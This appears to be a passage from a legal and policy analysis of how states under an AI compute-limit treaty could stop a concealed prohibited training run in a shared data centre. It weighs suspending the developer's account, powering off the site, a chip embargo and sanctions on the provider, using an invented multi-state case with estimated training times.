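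An exemption for essential customers such as hospitals is easier to abuse if it depends on who the customer is than if it depends on what the chips can do. Someone else may control an account in a hospital's name, and a real hospital could sublet its chips. An agreement could let essential customers keep their service but still inspect them, limit the number of chips in each group, and allow each group only slow connections to other chips. If each exempt account had at most 16 chips, a developer would need 313 accounts to assemble 5,000 chips, and the accounts would have to exchange data over connections too slow for efficient training. Hundreds of new medical companies with similar traffic would also attract attention.

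This would not satisfy every tenant. A hospital that trains its own model on patient scans needs fast links, and inspectors might have to rerun part of its work to check it. The hospital could object on privacy grounds, and Scher and Thiergart expect it will be hard to create a data centre that all sides trust with such reruns. The hospital might have to delay its training, though it could keep using its finished models.

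A wider shutdown is easiest to justify in the first hours, when inspectors know that a forbidden run is under way but not which accounts belong to it. They might reasonably pause all large jobs at the site and leave small ones running. The pause should then shrink as they clear each tenant, with a deadline after which they must justify keeping any chips off. If they cannot clear tenants because the provider kept poor records, the provider should be fined, and its customers should get their service back first.

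## A worked case of a prohibited training run in a shared data centre

The number of chips in a run determines how soon it will finish, and so how long inspectors have to clear other tenants. The States, companies and events in the case below are invented.

A private developer from State A rents 20,000 H100-equivalents in a data centre in State B. The provider has its head office in State C. The site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, and uninvolved tenants, including a hospital group, a bank and a weather service, use the other 80,000. The developer told the provider that it would run a finished chatbot, but it is training a new model that will exceed the limit.

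All three States are Parties to an agreement that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement copies the MIRI draft's complaint timetable and its duty to report in advance any run above 10²² FLOP, but nobody reported this run. It also requires each Party to take reasonable steps to stop its companies from exceeding the limit abroad.

State D, a fourth Party, makes AI chips and has promised in a separate treaty to let State A buy them. Four hours after the run begins, a former employee of the developer sends State D the job's settings, which its analysts believe are genuine. State D has no evidence that State A or the provider knew about the run.

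### How much time there is

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume that the chips train at half their maximum speed (50 percent utilisation) and use FP8, an eight-bit number format that is faster than the more common 16-bit one. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic".

Sixteen chips running for 7.3 days provide about 117 chip-days. The training limit is a hundred times that amount, or about 11,700 chip-days. The table divides this total by the number of chips to show how many days the run would take, alongside the time under the slower assumptions used earlier (16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation).

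| Chips in the run | FP8, 50 percent utilisation | 16-bit, 40 percent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | About 6 days | About 15 days |
| 20,000 | About 14 hours | About 35 hours |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | About 7 hours |

These times assume that doubling the number of chips halves the time. Large clusters lose some speed because their chips must exchange data, so a real run might take longer. Chips that match an H100 at 16-bit precision but cannot use FP8 would also be slower. At 50 percent utilisation, 20,000 of them would need about 28 hours.

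The developer cannot use FP8 to stay under the limit, because Article II of the MIRI draft counts the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The complaint timetable is too slow for this run. A Party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, and in that time the developer could train two such models and be halfway through a third. In the five days allowed for an explanation, it could finish eight. Even on the slower assumptions, the first run would end about an hour before the acknowledgement was due.

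A run on 2,000 chips would be only slightly easier to catch. If State D complained as soon as the run started, the explanation would be due with about 20 hours of training left. The host State then has 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, so the inspectors could arrive about four hours too late even if the Executive Council approved the inspection immediately. If States took all the time the timetable allows, the procedure could catch only runs on fewer than about 1,950 chips.

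With 20,000 chips, the run has reached roughly 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP when State D receives the evidence, and it will pass the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten hours. It had already passed the reporting threshold within nine minutes of starting, and the MIRI draft requires inspectors to approve a run of that size in writing before it starts. State B can therefore act against an unapproved run without waiting for it to exceed the training limit.

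Article IV of the draft requires a Party that discovers a run "above the designated thresholds" to report and halt it, but does not specify whether these include the reporting threshold. Including it makes more sense, since State B would otherwise have no duty to halt the run until the developer had broken the limit.

There would be even less time if the developer were modifying a model that existed before the agreement. The limit for post-training is 10²³ FLOP, which 20,000 chips would reach in about 84 minutes. State D would have learned of the run more than two hours after it passed that limit.

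### Four possible responses

The table applies the rules to these invented facts. No court has decided a comparable case, so the entries on legality are reasoned judgements. The speeds are rough estimates.

| | Close the developer's account | Power off the site | Stop chip exports to State A | Designate the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | State B's law; the provider's contract | State B's law, or a shutdown power in the agreement | Countermeasure by State D, if State A committed a breach | State D's sanctions law |
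| Target | Developer | Whole site | State A | Provider |
| Uninvolved capacity affected | None, if the account contains only the run | All 80,000 chips | None at the site, but other chip buyers in State A lose supplies | Potentially all 80,000 chips and the provider's other sites |
| Reversibility | High if the provider saves the job and its records | Partial, because a restart cannot undo harm from the outage | High for deliveries, lower for lost business | Low in practice, because customers may leave for good |
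| Speed | Minutes to an hour | About an hour | A day to order, months to slow training | Days or weeks |
| Likely legality | Strong | Weak while a narrower measure would work | Weak without proof of State A's own breach | Doubtful without proof that the provider knew |

Closing the account is the only response that is both fast enough and limited to the developer. State B can order it because the chips are on State B's territory, but State D cannot. State C could also press the provider's head office to act.

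The provider should suspend the account, not delete it, and block outgoing data immediately. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it out of the building in under three minutes. Stopping the training would achieve much less if the developer could take the unfinished model and continue elsewhere.

Powering off the site would stop four uninvolved chips for every chip in the run. In a one-day shutdown, the other tenants would lose 80,000 chip-days, nearly seven times what the whole prohibited run needs.

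The provider might respond with an investment claim against State B. If it did so under the 1965 convention on investment disputes, State C could not normally take countermeasures over the same dispute unless State B ignored the award, as the International Law Commission notes.

State D might consider a cyber operation to disable the site. Under the MIRI draft, it could argue that the case was too urgent to try sanctions first. But the operation would still have to be necessary, which is hard to show while State B is willing to have the provider suspend one account.

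Stopping chip exports to State A would not affect this run, because the developer is using chips already in State B. An embargo could be useful later if the developer had sent a copy of the model home and State A refused to have it deleted. State D would first need evidence of State A's own breach, such as proof that State A's regulator had ignored a warning. The International Law Commission says that a clearly disproportionate measure may suggest an intention to punish. A complete chip embargo on State A could be criticised on that ground if State B had stopped the run and no copy survived.

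Designating the provider would also come too late and could make the run harder to stop. Companies in State D might need a licence to help a sanctioned provider, even if their engineers understood the chips best and could find the job quickly. The provider's other customers would risk losing service, although they did not know about the run and, on the evidence so far, neither did the provider.

### What to do first

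State B can try narrow measures first because powering off the site is quick. Suppose an orderly shutdown takes one hour and State B wants a two-hour safety margin. With ten hours left, it has seven hours to stop the run another way before it must begin the shutdown. It should calculate this deadline from the faster training speed, since an estimate based on 35 hours would let a 14-hour run finish.

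A sensible order of action would be:

1. *At once:* State D sends its evidence to State B and files a complaint, but does not wait for the reply. State B orders the provider to suspend the developer's account, block outgoing data and preserve the logs.
2. *Within the next hour:* Inspectors check power and network readings to confirm that the 20,000 chips have stopped training. If they have not, the provider isolates that cluster.
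3. *By the seventh hour:* If training continues, State B begins to power off the developer's cluster, or the whole site if it cannot separate the two. It keeps essential tenants' chips on if inspectors can establish that they are not part of the run.
4. *Over the following days:* Inspectors work out how much training took place and look for copies of the model. State B hears the developer's defence and decides whether to prosecute. State D can consider sanctions on the developer.
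5. *After that:* State D considers a chip embargo if the evidence shows a breach by State A and State A refuses to put it right.

The list omits sanctions on the provider because nothing yet suggests that it did anything wrong. State D also has little reason to hold a chip shipment at the port as an urgent measure. The run does not depend on the shipment, and State D has no evidence against the government that would receive it.

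This plan depends on State B's cooperation. If State B ignored convincing evidence, State D could probably take countermeasures against it for failing to prevent the run. But withholding chips or money would be unlikely to stop the run within ten hours. A plea of necessity would probably fail for a run that had barely passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Unless the agreement provided a remote off-switch, State D might have no lawful way to stop the run in time.

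### Changing one fact at a time

#### State A is not a Party

The conclusion about chip exports changes if State A is not a party to the agreement. State A would not have breached the agreement, so State D could not use the run to justify breaking its promise to supply chips unless State A had broken some other obligation. The agreement's restrictions on sales to non-parties would not release State D from that promise either. If State D had made no such promise, it could refuse to supply the chips as retorsion, provided no trade rule prohibited the refusal.

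If State A has not joined the agreement, State B should still suspend the account, because the developer is using chips on State B's territory and must obey its law. Blocking outgoing data becomes more important, because State A would have no duty under the agreement to delete a copy that reached its territory.

#### The provider knew

If messages show that the provider's managers knew about the run and helped the developer describe it as a chatbot, sanctions on the provider are much easier to justify, because it knowingly helped. State B could also prosecute the provider if its law made such help a crime.

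The 80,000 other chips would still belong to tenants who had done nothing wrong. A fine or a prosecution of the managers would punish the provider without interrupting the tenants' service. If State D nevertheless sanctioned the company, it should issue a licence at the same time so that lawful customers could continue while they looked for another provider. If its law allowed, State B could go further and appoint an independent manager to run the site.

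State B would also have to handle the first hour differently, because it could not trust the provider to suspend the account unsupervised. The managers might delete the logs or warn the developer. If inspectors or police can secure the records within minutes, they should do that first and then watch the provider's staff stop the job.

The managers' knowledge would not by itself make State C responsible, because the provider is a private company. But once State C had the messages, it could no longer claim ignorance. If it let the provider continue helping the developer, it might breach its own duty not to permit such assistance.

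#### The provider cannot identify the job

Suppose the developer rented its chips through dozens of resellers, and the provider's records do not show which accounts belong together. The provider could not then stop the run by closing one account, so the conclusion about powering off the site may change.

State B could try slowing all the chips first. Article VII of the MIRI draft allows the technical body to limit how fast chips operate, and operators can usually do this through software. At a tenth of normal speed, the remaining ten hours of training would take 100 hours, just over four days. The hospital group might still be able to read its most urgent scans, though much more slowly. Inspectors would have more time to trace the accounts, but every tenant would suffer some disruption.

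They could then concentrate on large groups of chips that exchange data quickly. Suppose 30,000 of the 80,000 uninvolved chips belong to such groups, including those running the weather service's simulations. Pausing all the large groups would stop the run while letting the other 50,000 uninvolved chips return to normal speed. As inspectors cleared each group, its owner could resume work.

If the provider could not slow the chips or separate the large groups in time, State B would have no narrower way to stop the run than powering off the whole site. It would then have a strong case for doing so, provided it kept the shutdown as short as possible. The provider's poor records would still not entitle State D to disable the site without State B's consent.

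#### The evidence proves false

Suppose the former employee forged the settings and the developer was running a chatbot, as it had told the provider. Any chip embargo on State A would then have been unlawful from the start, and State D might owe compensation despite its honest mistake. If the provider lost customers after State D sanctioned it, removing it from the sanctions list would not bring them back.

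State B's order to suspend the account might still have been lawful. Many national laws allow an official to stop an activity temporarily on reasonable suspicion, and a mistaken suspicion would not by itself make the order unlawful. State B's law and any investment treaty protecting the developer would determine whether it could recover its losses.

A mistaken one-day suspension would waste 20,000 of the developer's chip-days and interrupt its chatbot. Powering off the site for the same day would waste 100,000 chip-days and could endanger the hospital group's patients. The possibility of a mistake is therefore another reason to suspend the account first.

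It also gives State B a reason to hesitate, because State B might have to pay for losses caused by acting on State D's evidence. State D could offer in advance to cover those losses if its evidence proved false. State B could then act faster, and State D would have a financial reason to check the settings before passing them on.
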